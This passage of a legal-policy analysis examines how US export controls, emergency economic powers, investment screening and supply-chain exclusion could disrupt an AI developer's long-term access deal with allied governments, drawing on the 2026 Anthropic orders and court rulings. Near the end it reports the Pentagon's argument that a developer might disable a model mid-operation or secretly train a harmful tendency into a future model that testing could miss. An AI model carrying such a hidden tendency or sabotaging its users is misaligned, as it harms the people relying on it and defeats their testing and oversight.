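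The government has a reasonable argument for using this provision. A risk of diversion is enough, so it doesn't have to show that a Russian intelligence officer has an account. The provision also covers intelligence services "wherever located", and an online user can easily lie about where they are. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for finding such a risk.

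The problem is the order's breadth. Section 744.22 allows a licence requirement for "specific exports", but Commerce imposed one for exports to every foreign person, regardless of country or use. Mayer Brown found no precedent for this. If a general risk of diversion were enough, BIS could use a rule about a few countries' military intelligence services to stop almost any export to anyone, since buyers can resell or share most things. A judge who read "specific" strictly might well find that Commerce had exceeded its authority. But Commerce could reduce this problem next time by writing a narrower letter.

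The second provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It is a better basis for a worldwide order because it does not depend on a list of hostile countries, and a leading AI model is an obvious candidate for an emerging technology.

The weakness here is procedural. The U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies* section requires the president to set up a "regular, ongoing interagency process", involving departments such as Defense, Energy and State, to identify these technologies. The controls are meant for technologies identified through that process. Fable 5 had been on the market for three days. If the agencies had not identified it, or models of its type, Anthropic could argue that the government could not yet impose interim controls.

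Both provisions also apply only if the models are items that the regulations cover. To count as "technology", a model has to be information that someone needs for another item, and Mayer Brown pointed out that Commerce had not identified such an item. The regulations' definition of technology has included the word "models" since at least 1996, but the word there does not refer to AI models.

### Weights, outputs and hosted access

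Even if Claude is a controlled item, the government still has to show that someone exports it. Whether there is an export may depend on what the foreign partner receives, which could be the weights, the model's outputs or the ability to use the model.

Export controls apply most clearly to model weights. If the developer sent a copy to a partner's data centre in Europe, it would be sending an item out of the United States, which is an export in the ordinary sense. According to the Harvard Law Review, giving a foreign employee in the United States direct access to the weights is probably a deemed export. But a control on weights alone would not affect ordinary users of a hosted model. Rozenshtein warned that it would mainly affect the developer's foreign researchers, some of whom might be needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

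The regulations also exempt published software. The Harvard Law Review suggested that Anthropic might use this exemption because Fable 5 was so widely available. That seems optimistic, since Anthropic had let the public use the model but had not published it. The exemption fits open-weight models much better, because anyone can download them.

Outputs are a harder case. A model's answer can be technology if it contains information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein's example is an answer that would help someone use controlled software or equipment for cyberattacks. This theory avoids the question of whether the user has received anything, because the user plainly receives the answer. But it supports controlling certain answers, which a developer could try to block with filters. To justify cutting off all foreign use, the government would have to argue that the filters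 don't work well enough, which was the factual dispute in June. Harvard Law Review also objects that Commerce's letter named the models but no particular outputs.

Commerce's position is weakest on hosted access, because a user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

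BIS had also told companies for years that cloud services were generally not exports. In January 2009 it decided that providing computing capacity over the internet was not subject to the regulations. BIS (2014), as quoted by the software trade group BSA, concluded that "there is no export of software" when customers use software in the cloud without downloading it. Both opinions were still on the bureau's website when Mayer Brown wrote about the June order. They leave the government some room to control outputs, because BIS accepted in 2014 that there "may be export of technology" when a server sends its results back to the user.

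Commerce's best reply is probably that access gradually gives away the technology through distillation, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and uses the answers to train another model to copy some of its abilities. Harvard Law Review responds with an analogy to ordinary software. The regulations don't treat giving object code, the version of a program that computers run, to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

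The analogy isn't perfect. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of distilling its models, so the risk is more than theoretical. But that risk is a better reason to act against users who send suspicious volumes of questions than to treat every foreigner's first prompt as an export.

Commerce can almost certainly control the delivery of weights, can probably control some outputs, and probably has no general power over hosted access under current law. But Anthropic obeyed the June letter within hours, and any developer would be tempted to do the same. The company risked penalties if it refused, and the foreign customers who had the most to gain from a refusal could not make that decision.

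### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress may soon remove most of the doubt about hosted access. On 12 January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369-22 for the Remote Access Security Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Its supporters were mainly worried about chips. Export controls can stop a Chinese company from buying advanced AI chips, but they don't generally stop it from renting the same chips in a data centre in another country. Representative Bill Huizenga argued in the debate that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either", according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

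The bill would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items in the same way as exports. Its sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that existing controls on physical exports "do not apply to remote access of items". His statement is useful evidence for a company challenging an order like the one in June, because five months before that order the House had voted to create a power that Commerce then acted as if it already had. The evidence isn't conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law only to clarify an existing power. Gabe Amo, who led the debate for the Democrats, said only that current law does not "explicitly cover" remote access.

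The bill is also broader than some of its supporters suggested. It covers access by any "foreign person" through a network if the commerce secretary determines that the use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. A friendly government's tax office would fall within that definition. Representative Michael Baumgartner told colleagues that the bill was about foreign persons of concern, from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but the text in the same record has no such limit.

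Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), in December 2025. In *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), the law firm Freshfields reported that the bill was still waiting for a Senate vote on 30 July 2026 and thought Congress might pass it as part of the annual defence bill. According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026), the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October, but the full Senate had yet to do so.

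Which version passes could matter a great deal for AI models. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* criticises the Senate text for defining "cloud infrastructure services" too narrowly. A law limited to infrastructure might cover partners who rent accelerators but not partners who only send prompts to a finished model. The House text more naturally covers both, provided the model is itself a controlled item.

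### How often the chip rules have changed

Chips are physical goods, so selling them abroad is plainly an export. The recent history of chip export controls is therefore a good guide to how the government behaves when its authority is clear.

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. It set country-by-country caps on exports of advanced chips and added the weights of some AI models to the control list. In May the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule because it "stifled American innovation". Mayer Brown describes this as a policy of not enforcing the rule. Officials can reverse such a policy without writing a new rule, so it offers less protection than repeal.

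Nvidia designed its H20 chip to stay within US limits on sales to China, but this did not protect the company when the rules changed. In April 2025 the administration stopped the sales, then allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

The government later began to approve sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's most powerful chips. Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, pressed staff to approve the sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). The government also negotiated a share of revenue from some chip sales to China (Section 6).

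Few H200s reached China at first, despite the approvals. Kessler told a House committee on 14 July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Shipments also needed Beijing's permission. In August China approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, under its own case-by-case import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's US licence was thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside mainland China. James thought it was too late for Nvidia, because Chinese-made chips had taken over the market while the two governments were deciding.

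The rules may soon change again. In July 2026 there was a move to put three more export-control measures aimed at China into the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Allied governments can reasonably expect better treatment than China, which is a rival, but the speed of these changes is still a risk for anyone with a ten-year contract. The Diffusion Rule lasted about four months, the halt on H20 sales three months and the Anthropic order 18 days. Very few of these changes gave customers time to build an alternative.

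### What happens to the release-day promise

Suppose the developer in the access agreement releases a new model on a Tuesday and gives the partners access that day, as promised. On Friday it receives a letter like the one Anthropic received. The partners would lose the model after three days, and they would be without it for nearly three weeks if the dispute took as long to settle as Anthropic's did.

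Anthropic's older models stayed online in June, so the partners could probably keep running an older model on their 30,000 accelerators. The $30 million of fees for an 18-day interruption would then overstate their loss, unless their services depended on the new model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's customer guide, warned that the risk of such dependence is higher for software that switches automatically to the newest model. It also advised customers to check that an older model met their own policies before switching to it. A partner could do that check in advance and keep the older model ready.

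The UK's AI Security Institute found that being an ally would be little help. A partner government is a foreign person under the regulations, and every official in it is likely to be one too. The developer could apply for a licence, but BIS must review applications with a "presumption of denial" under section 744.22. The section preserves only one licence exception, for the US government's own exports, so the partners could not use it.

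Foreign partners could be worse off if the developer could check its users' nationality. Anthropic had to shut out its American customers as well, which gave them a reason to complain and one of them a reason to sue. If a developer could cut off only foreigners, American customers would keep their access, and the government would face less pressure at home to lift the order. Checks that identify approved organisations are more useful, because officials can then exempt those organisations by name, as they did for some US users of Mythos 5 on 26 June.

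Holding the weights would help foreign partners only if they received them before any letter arrived. Even then, controls on reexport and in-country transfer can apply after an item leaves the United States, so a partner might need US permission to share the weights with an ally or even with another agency in its own country. The US government could also stop the developer from sending updates.

The partners' share of the cluster is safer for now because BIS's published opinions treat renting out computing capacity as a service that the regulations do not cover. But BIS could withdraw those opinions, and the Remote Access Security Act would give it clear authority to restrict the partners' use of the chips.

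Export controls could also weaken the joint board. The partners' representatives need technical information to decide whether a new model is safe to release. If that information is controlled technology, showing it to them in a meeting could count as an export that requires a licence. The partners would still have their veto, but they might have to vote without seeing the test results or the details of the safeguards. Well before the first vote, the developer should therefore find out what it can lawfully show the board and apply for any licence it needs.

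The contract should also define "release day". If the government asks the developer to start with a small group of American organisations, the partners will want release day to mean the first delivery to any outside customer, while the developer will want it to mean the first day it can lawfully supply the partners. The partners' definition would put the developer in breach if it voluntarily agreed to the government's request. But neither definition would get the partners the model while an order forbidding delivery was in force.

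## Checking emergency economic powers and forced sales: can dealings or ownership be blocked?

The June order to Anthropic depended on the doubtful claim that a foreigner who uses a hosted model receives an export. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 doesn't require an export. Once the president has declared an emergency, he can block payments, services and contracts in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and the three allied governments have an interest in the access agreement. A separate law on foreign investment lets the government review deals that give foreigners a say in an American business, and sometimes undo them years later.

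### Declaring, blocking and licensing

Before using emergency economic powers, the president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to US national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes largely from abroad, and declare a national emergency over it. According to the Supreme Court in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), he can then "regulate, direct and compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit" almost any dealing in property in which a foreign country or one of its nationals has an interest.

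He does this through an executive order, often the same one that declares the emergency. A typical order describes the conduct it is aimed at and lets the Treasury name the targets. The Treasury's sanctions office, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), then adds people, companies or government bodies to a public list. Americans who hold a target's property must freeze it and stop dealing with the target. The target still owns the property but cannot use, sell or move it. OFAC applies the same treatment to any company in which blocked parties together own at least 50%.

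Some orders forbid a kind of service without freezing assets. OFAC's sanctions on Russia already cover certain "cloud-based services", according to Harvard Law Review. These services are much closer to hosted AI than anything in the export regulations. A 2023 emergency order also led to Treasury rules that restrict American investment in Chinese companies developing some kinds of AI.

OFAC can make exceptions to a ban by issuing licences, which it can later withdraw. A general licence lets anyone carry out a type of transaction, such as winding down existing contracts by a set date, while a specific licence covers one applicant.

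A company can owe a civil penalty even if it broke the rules by accident. The maximum is twice the value of the transaction, or a fixed sum of a few hundred thousand dollars if that is higher. Wilful violations carry fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. Suppose the partners split the $600 million annual fee equally and the developer served one of them for a year in breach of a ban. The civil penalty could reach $400 million, far more than the fine for disobeying a production order, so a sensible developer would stop serving that customer rather than risk it.

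### Are a model's answers "informational materials"?

IEEPA does not cover a deal between two American companies in which no foreigner has an interest. But the statute covers "any" foreign interest in property, and Treasury rules treat contracts and services as property. The access agreement therefore creates the foreign interest that a domestic supply contract would lack.

The more promising limit for AI companies is an exception for information, which Congress added in 1988 and widened in 1994. Under it, the president cannot use IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of informational materials, such as publications, films, photographs and news feeds, in any format. In 2020, two federal judges blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok, partly because they found the restrictions probably violated this exception.

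A model's answers are usually text, images or code, sent over the internet like a news feed. Harvard Law Review describes both Claude Fable 5 and its outputs as "arguably informational materials". Legion LegalTech made this argument in its lawsuit over the June order, but the case ended without a ruling.

The government's best argument rests on OFAC's regulations, which protect only materials that are "fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction. Unlike a book, an answer that a model writes after the customer sends a prompt does not meet that test, and OFAC could call it a custom service. But the words "fully created" are not in the statute, and since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so a court might well protect the model's answers.

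OFAC's test fits model weights better than it fits a model's answers, because a weights file is complete before anyone sends it. But weights look less like a publication unless the developer has released them to the public. The exception also leaves out some exports that the government controls on other security grounds, so a valid export control on the weights could remove them from the exception.

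Even a generous reading of the exception would protect only part of the access agreement, because renting accelerators and promising a partner a fixed share of a cluster are not exchanges of information. The exception also applies only to IEEPA, so a government worried about losing this argument could use export controls instead.

### Why emergencies last

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 after investigators found that the country had been in a state of emergency for more than 40 years. Under the Act, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Congress also gave itself the power to end one by a vote of both chambers, without the president's signature.

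Neither the yearly renewal requirement nor Congress's power to end an emergency has worked as intended. Some experts regard the renewal as a formality (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024, *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*). The Supreme Court ruled in another case that Congress could not cancel executive action without sending its decision to the president. To end an emergency, Congress now needs a joint resolution, which the president can veto, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Until 2023, Congress had never tried to end an emergency that invoked IEEPA.

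Casey and colleagues found that presidents had declared 77 emergencies under IEEPA by 1 September 2025, and that 46 were still in force. These emergencies often last nearly a decade, about as long as the access agreement. The oldest began with the Iranian hostage crisis in 1979. On 3 November 2026 the president renewed it for another year because relations with Iran "have not yet normalized", according to the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026).

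New emergencies are also easy to declare. In August 2026 the president declared one over the country's main electricity system (White House, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System*, 2026).

Friendly countries are not exempt from emergency declarations. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 2025 declarations over drugs crossing the Canadian border and over the policies of Brazil's government. It also shows that the president renewed the emergency over US trade deficits in March 2026, a month after the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs he had based on it. The emergency remained available as a basis for other measures.

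Each measure a president takes under a declared emergency has to "deal with" the declared threat, so he cannot use an old emergency for any purpose he likes. For example, if the declared threat were a trade deficit, cutting allies off from American AI would be a strange response, because it would reduce exports. But the president can declare a new emergency on the day he wants to act, so this requirement offers little protection.

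### Three cases on the limits of presidential power

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills just before a strike. The owners sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled 6-3 against the government. No statute authorised the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected a similar power five years earlier. The president's command of the armed forces also did not allow him to take private property to keep production going at home.

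Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become the usual framework for analysing such disputes. He thought the president's power was strongest with Congress's approval, uncertain when Congress was silent, and weakest against Congress's wishes. He also warned that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) begins with that warning and calls on Congress and the courts to rein in the current president.

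Under *Youngstown*, the president cannot take over a data centre just because he thinks the country needs it, but a statute may authorise him to do so. The Selective Service Act lets him take possession of a plant or other facility if its owner refuses certain compulsory military orders, provided the government pays fair compensation. The Act refers to "articles or materials", so an AI developer could argue that it does not cover computing services.

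*Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) shows how much a president can do to private contracts when he has a statute and a diplomatic reason. Dames & Moore, an American engineering firm, claimed that Iran owed it about $3.4 million for studying sites for an Iranian nuclear plant. It sued and obtained a court order holding Iranian bank assets as security for payment. In January 1981, as part of the deal that freed the American hostages, the United States agreed to end such lawsuits, release the assets and send the claims to an international tribunal.

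The Supreme Court upheld the president's actions. IEEPA let him "nullify" the firm's hold on the assets, which it had obtained only under a revocable Treasury licence. Suspending the lawsuits was harder to justify. As the Yale Journal on Regulation points out, the court found that authority outside IEEPA, in Congress's long acceptance of presidents settling claims with foreign governments.

If the United States settled a dispute with one of the partners, the president might similarly move the developer's claim against that partner for unpaid fees out of the American courts. Dames & Moore gives less support for cancelling a partner's claim against the developer, because that case involved an American company suing a foreign state. The Supreme Court has since called the decision "exceedingly narrow".

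In 2025 President Trump used two IEEPA emergencies to impose tariffs of 25% on most goods from Canada and Mexico, at least 10% on goods from all trading partners, and at one point a total of 145% on most Chinese goods. Small businesses and 12 states sued, and on 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held 6-3 in *Learning Resources* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs.

The majority relied mainly on the statute's wording. The government's case depended on the power to "regulate" imports, but IEEPA does not mention tariffs or duties, and the government could not name any other law in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. IEEPA also lets the president regulate exports, which the Constitution forbids taxing. In almost half a century, no president had read IEEPA as allowing tariffs.

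### What the tariff ruling means for AI services

The ruling does not prevent the president from banning AI services to foreigners. The majority listed blocking imports and prohibiting transactions among the actions IEEPA allows. It described tariffs as different in kind from those powers, so the government could not argue that a power to forbid something must include the milder power to tax it.

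Under IEEPA, the president can therefore probably forbid a developer to serve a foreign customer, but he cannot tax that customer's requests. A licence fee would raise a similar problem if its purpose was to raise revenue. These limits might make a ban slightly less attractive to a government that hoped to earn money from it, but the partners would still lose their service if one were imposed.

Only three of the six justices in the *Learning Resources* majority relied on the major questions doctrine (Section 2). The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough, and the three dissenters wanted an exception to the doctrine for foreign affairs. A developer using the doctrine to challenge a ban on foreign access would therefore have to win over justices who either saw no need for it or doubted that it applied to foreign affairs. The developer would also be challenging a power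 to "prohibit" that the statute explicitly grants.

The ruling is more useful against a novel demand. If the president used "direct and compel" to make a developer retrain a model, a judge could ask whether Congress meant those words to cover retraining. But the court did not decide whether any of the declared threats was real. It also did not need to settle the government's argument that judges cannot review an emergency declaration.

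### The 2019 technology order

Presidents can also use IEEPA to keep foreign technology out of the United States. In May 2019 Trump declared an emergency over information and communications technology and services from "foreign adversaries". His Executive Order 13873 lets the Commerce Department prohibit transactions involving technology from companies that an adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. Commerce's list of adversaries includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The president renewed the emergency in May 2026, according to the Brennan Center.

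Commerce first used this authority against a single company in 2024, when it banned the Russian security firm Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. New sales had to stop within a month and updates within about 100 days. Customers could keep the software they had, but without updates it soon became useless against new threats. In January 2025, Commerce issued a rule against Chinese and Russian software and hardware in internet-connected cars, with several years' notice.

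The TikTok restrictions that the judges blocked in 2020 came from an expansion of the same emergency. These cases suggest that the order works best against products with a security function and worst against services that mainly carry speech. A foreign chatbot would fall in between.

The order would have been a poor basis for the June directive to Anthropic. Harvard Law Review argues that the order was designed for technology coming into the country, and it depends on identifying a foreign adversary. An American model sold to a German ministry is leaving the country, and Germany is not a foreign adversary.

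The partners should still ask what equipment the cluster contains. If the developer used networking equipment from a Chinese supplier, Commerce could prohibit further dealings in that equipment, including updates and repairs. Part of the cluster might then be out of service while the developer replaced it.

### Investment screening

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of government departments, chaired by the Treasury, that reviews foreign investment for national-security risks. Its authority comes from section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which does not expire with the rest of the Act.

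CFIUS can review any merger, acquisition or joint venture that could give a foreign person control of a US business. A foreign person can have control with much less than a majority of the shares, because control includes the power to decide important company matters through board seats, special shares or contracts.

Since a 2018 reform, CFIUS can also review some smaller investments in businesses that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A large AI developer would probably qualify through its users' data alone. The investor must acquire some equity, along with at least one of the following:

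- access to important technical information that is not public;
- a seat on the board, or the right to observe it or nominate a member;
- a role in significant decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data.

The parties usually notify CFIUS voluntarily, but they must file for some deals, including certain investments by foreign governments. A full review takes up to 45 days, and an investigation can add another 45 or slightly more. The president then has 15 days to decide whether to block the deal.

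More often, CFIUS negotiates conditions. It may require a company to deny foreign owners access to certain data, appoint a government-approved security officer, or host sensitive systems in the United States. Breaking such an agreement can lead to large fines and a new review.

If a buyer closes a deal without seeking clearance, the government can still force it to sell years later. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Chinese company Suirui to sell Jupiter Systems, an American maker of video-display equipment that it had bought in 2020. Clearance greatly reduces this risk, though CFIUS can reopen a case if a party gave it false information or seriously broke the conditions of clearance.

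*Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) shows that a court may do little for a buyer ordered to sell. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon in 2012, near US Navy training airspace. It notified CFIUS only after the purchase closed. President Obama ordered it to sell the projects and remove its equipment.

The law bars courts from reviewing the president's findings and his decision to block a deal. But a federal appeals court in Washington held that this did not bar a claim that the procedure was unfair. Ralls had property rights in the wind farm projects, so the government had to tell it the basis for the decision, show it the unclassified evidence and give it a chance to respond. The company had no right to see classified evidence, and the court did not decide whether the wind farms were dangerous. Ralls later settled with the government and gave up the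 projects.

The decision gives an investor some leverage because the government has to reveal at least part of its case. But it doesn't make the outcome much easier to change, and the evidence that matters may be classified.

### When the government becomes a shareholder

A government that owns part of a company can influence it without issuing an order. Since 2025 the US government has taken stakes in several companies it considers important to national security. These deals are usually negotiated, so they fall outside the definition of an override power, although the company may feel it has little choice (Section 6).

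The US government can block some of US Steel's decisions with a single share. Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in June 2025, after President Biden had blocked the deal and Trump had ordered a new CFIUS review. As a condition of the deal, the government received a "golden share", which carries consent rights instead of a financial stake. The companies need the president's consent to move US Steel's headquarters, transfer production or jobs abroad, or close certain plants, among other things. In September 2025 US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois, reportedly after the administration threatened to use the share.

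The Intel deal gave the government a larger financial stake but fewer formal powers. In August 2025, the government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker for $8.9 billion, using grants it had awarded but mostly not yet paid. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. A month earlier, the Pentagon had agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare-earths producer, which could make the Pentagon the company's largest shareholder.

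When the government takes a stake in a developer, the terms matter far more to customers than the size of the stake. A passive 10% stake need not affect the access agreement, but a single golden share could give Washington a say over where the developer puts its data centres or whether it can transfer weights abroad. Customers may have no vote on such a deal, so a long contract should at least require the developer to tell them about it.

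### The partners' payments and board seats

If the president declares an emergency over one partner's policies and OFAC blocks that government, the developer has to stop serving it. If the partner has paid its $200 million for the year in advance, the developer cannot refund the unused part without a licence, and the money may stay in a blocked account for years. Under monthly billing, the partner would have about $16.7 million at risk at a time.

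The other two partners could continue if each had its own contract. They would be less safe if all three had bought the service through a joint company. If they held equal shares and one partner were blocked, its 33% stake would be below OFAC's 50% threshold. If two were blocked, their combined stake would be 67%, and the third partner would lose the service too, even though nobody had accused it of anything.

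A freeze would also affect the vote on model releases, because IEEPA covers "exercising any right, power, or privilege" over property with a foreign interest. The blocked government probably could not use its veto. If the contract required all three members to be present, the freeze could stop the board from approving any release. The partners should agree in advance that a suspended seat does not count towards the quorum.

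Full blocking of an ally is unlikely, since it would disrupt trade and military cooperation far beyond AI. A narrower ban on providing certain models to certain foreign agencies is more plausible, and would stop the service without freezing the partner's bank accounts.

CFIUS is a more immediate concern for the board seats. The agreement probably does not count as an acquisition or investment, because the partners are buying a service and hold no shares, although their veto over releases resembles the power to decide an important company matter. That would change if they set up a joint venture with the developer to run the cluster, or took even a small block of shares along with their seats and access to unpublished test results.

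Investors from some allies (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom) can qualify for an exemption from the rules on smaller investments, but not from review of deals that give them control.

If the partners replaced their contractual seats with shares, rights in the company's charter might bind the developer more firmly, but CFIUS could impose conditions on those rights or the president could order the partners to sell. If they want shares anyway, they should seek CFIUS clearance before closing. Otherwise they might spend years building services around the developer and then have to sell their stake on the government's timetable.

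## Checking exclusion, and what the courts will do: the supply-chain cases of 2026

The US government can also refuse to buy from a developer and make its own contractors do the same. Two laws give the defence secretary this power. In March 2026 Hegseth used both against Anthropic, after the company refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. An exclusion like this would threaten the foreign partners in the access agreement less directly than an export control, because the developer could lawfully keep serving them.

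The lawsuits that followed still matter to the partners because the rulings are the best guide so far to what a developer can expect if it challenges an override power. No court has ruled on a production order or an export order against an AI developer, but two have ruled on Anthropic's exclusion, and they reached opposite results on largely the same facts.

### The two exclusion laws

Congress passed the first law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 because it feared that a global supply chain for computer equipment left military systems open to attack. The law lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, military command or weapons. It defines supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage such a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise subvert" it in order to spy on it or disrupt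 it.

The secretary must first consult procurement officials. He must then find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and he must tell Congress which alternatives he considered. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. But section 3252 does not require anyone to hear from the supplier.

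The second law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Other agency heads can use it too, and it covers information technology more generally. Its definition of supply-chain risk is similar, but uses "any person" instead of "an adversary" and "otherwise manipulate" instead of "otherwise subvert".

Section 4713 gives suppliers more protection on paper. The agency normally has to tell the supplier that it is considering exclusion, explain why as far as security allows, and give it 30 days to respond. But if the agency head finds that an urgent national security interest requires it, he can exclude the supplier first, then give notice and consider the response as soon as practicable.

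Both laws let the Pentagon refuse to contract directly with the supplier and require other contractors to keep its products out of the work the exclusion covers. For example, a company that builds a command system might have to replace Claude in that system, but neither law lets the secretary forbid it to use Claude in its payroll office.

Suppliers also challenge exclusions under the two laws in different courts. A supplier excluded under section 4713 has 60 days from the notice to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, according to Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*. A supplier excluded under section 3252 can sue in a federal trial court. Section 3252 bars some court review when the government limits disclosure of its decision, but Lawfare, a national-security law publication, identified several ways around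 the bar, and the bar did not stop Anthropic's case. A company excluded under both laws has to win in both courts to have both exclusions lifted.

### From social media posts to lawsuits

Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic was 5:00 pm on Friday 27 February. Dario Amodei publicly refused Hegseth's terms on the 26th. At 3:47 pm on the 27th, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but allowed six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out.

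A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have forced Amazon to choose between Anthropic, which it supplies with computing power, and the military, to which it sells cloud services. Just Security's *What Hegseth’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation of Anthropic Does and Doesn’t Mean* noted no sign yet of a formal designation.

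Civilian agencies acted on the president's post within hours. The federal personnel office blocked access to Claude, and State Department staff received an internal instruction "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". These details come from the main California ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, afterwards wrote a four-page risk memorandum dated Monday 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. According to the brief Anthropic (2026) filed in the D.C. Circuit, the company did not receive the section 4713 determination itself until 19 March.

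The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The California court dates this order to 5 March and the D.C. Circuit's opinion dates it to 6 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael had still been negotiating on the morning of 4 March, when he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

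Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March.

### The four rulings

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects a party that will probably win its case and would suffer lasting harm by waiting. It stopped the government from carrying out the president's order, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings and the section 3252 designation. Lin rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential adversary for disagreeing with it, as SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) reported. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic or prevent officials from switching suppliers in the usual ways.

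On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while it considered the case. The three judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains vital AI technology during a war. They agreed to speed up the case, however, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic therefore remained excluded from Pentagon work under section 4713, although a judge had already blocked its exclusion under the other law.

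On 27 August, Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims, without a trial because the two sides did not dispute the important facts. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process, and violated both the substantive and procedural requirements of section 3252. She rejected a separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled for some agencies that had taken only interim steps or none. She held that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction and refused the government's request to delay it by seven days.

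On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude posed a risk covered by the statute. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not reach the free-speech question, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). (The Clearinghouse's summary has her saying that Anthropic did fall within the statute, apparently because it leaves out a "not".)

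After these rulings, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its supply chain under section 4713. Civilian agencies can't enforce the president's post, and defence contractors can use Claude for business unrelated to the military.

### Deference and the evidence of risk

Both courts accepted that judges should defer to the government on national security. They differed on how much evidence the government needed before that deference applied.

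In his memorandum, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic replied with detailed evidence that it could do neither. It hands over a finished model that runs on systems it cannot access, so it cannot see the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new model before approving it.

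The government offered Lin no evidence against this account. It instead argued more narrowly that Anthropic might secretly train a harmful tendency into a future model and that testing might miss it. Lin answered that this is true of any supplier's models, because nobody can fully see how they work. Anthropic differed only in that the Pentagon had lost "trust" in it, which she thought was mainly because of the company's public criticism. Even with maximum deference, she found no concrete basis for suspecting sabotage.

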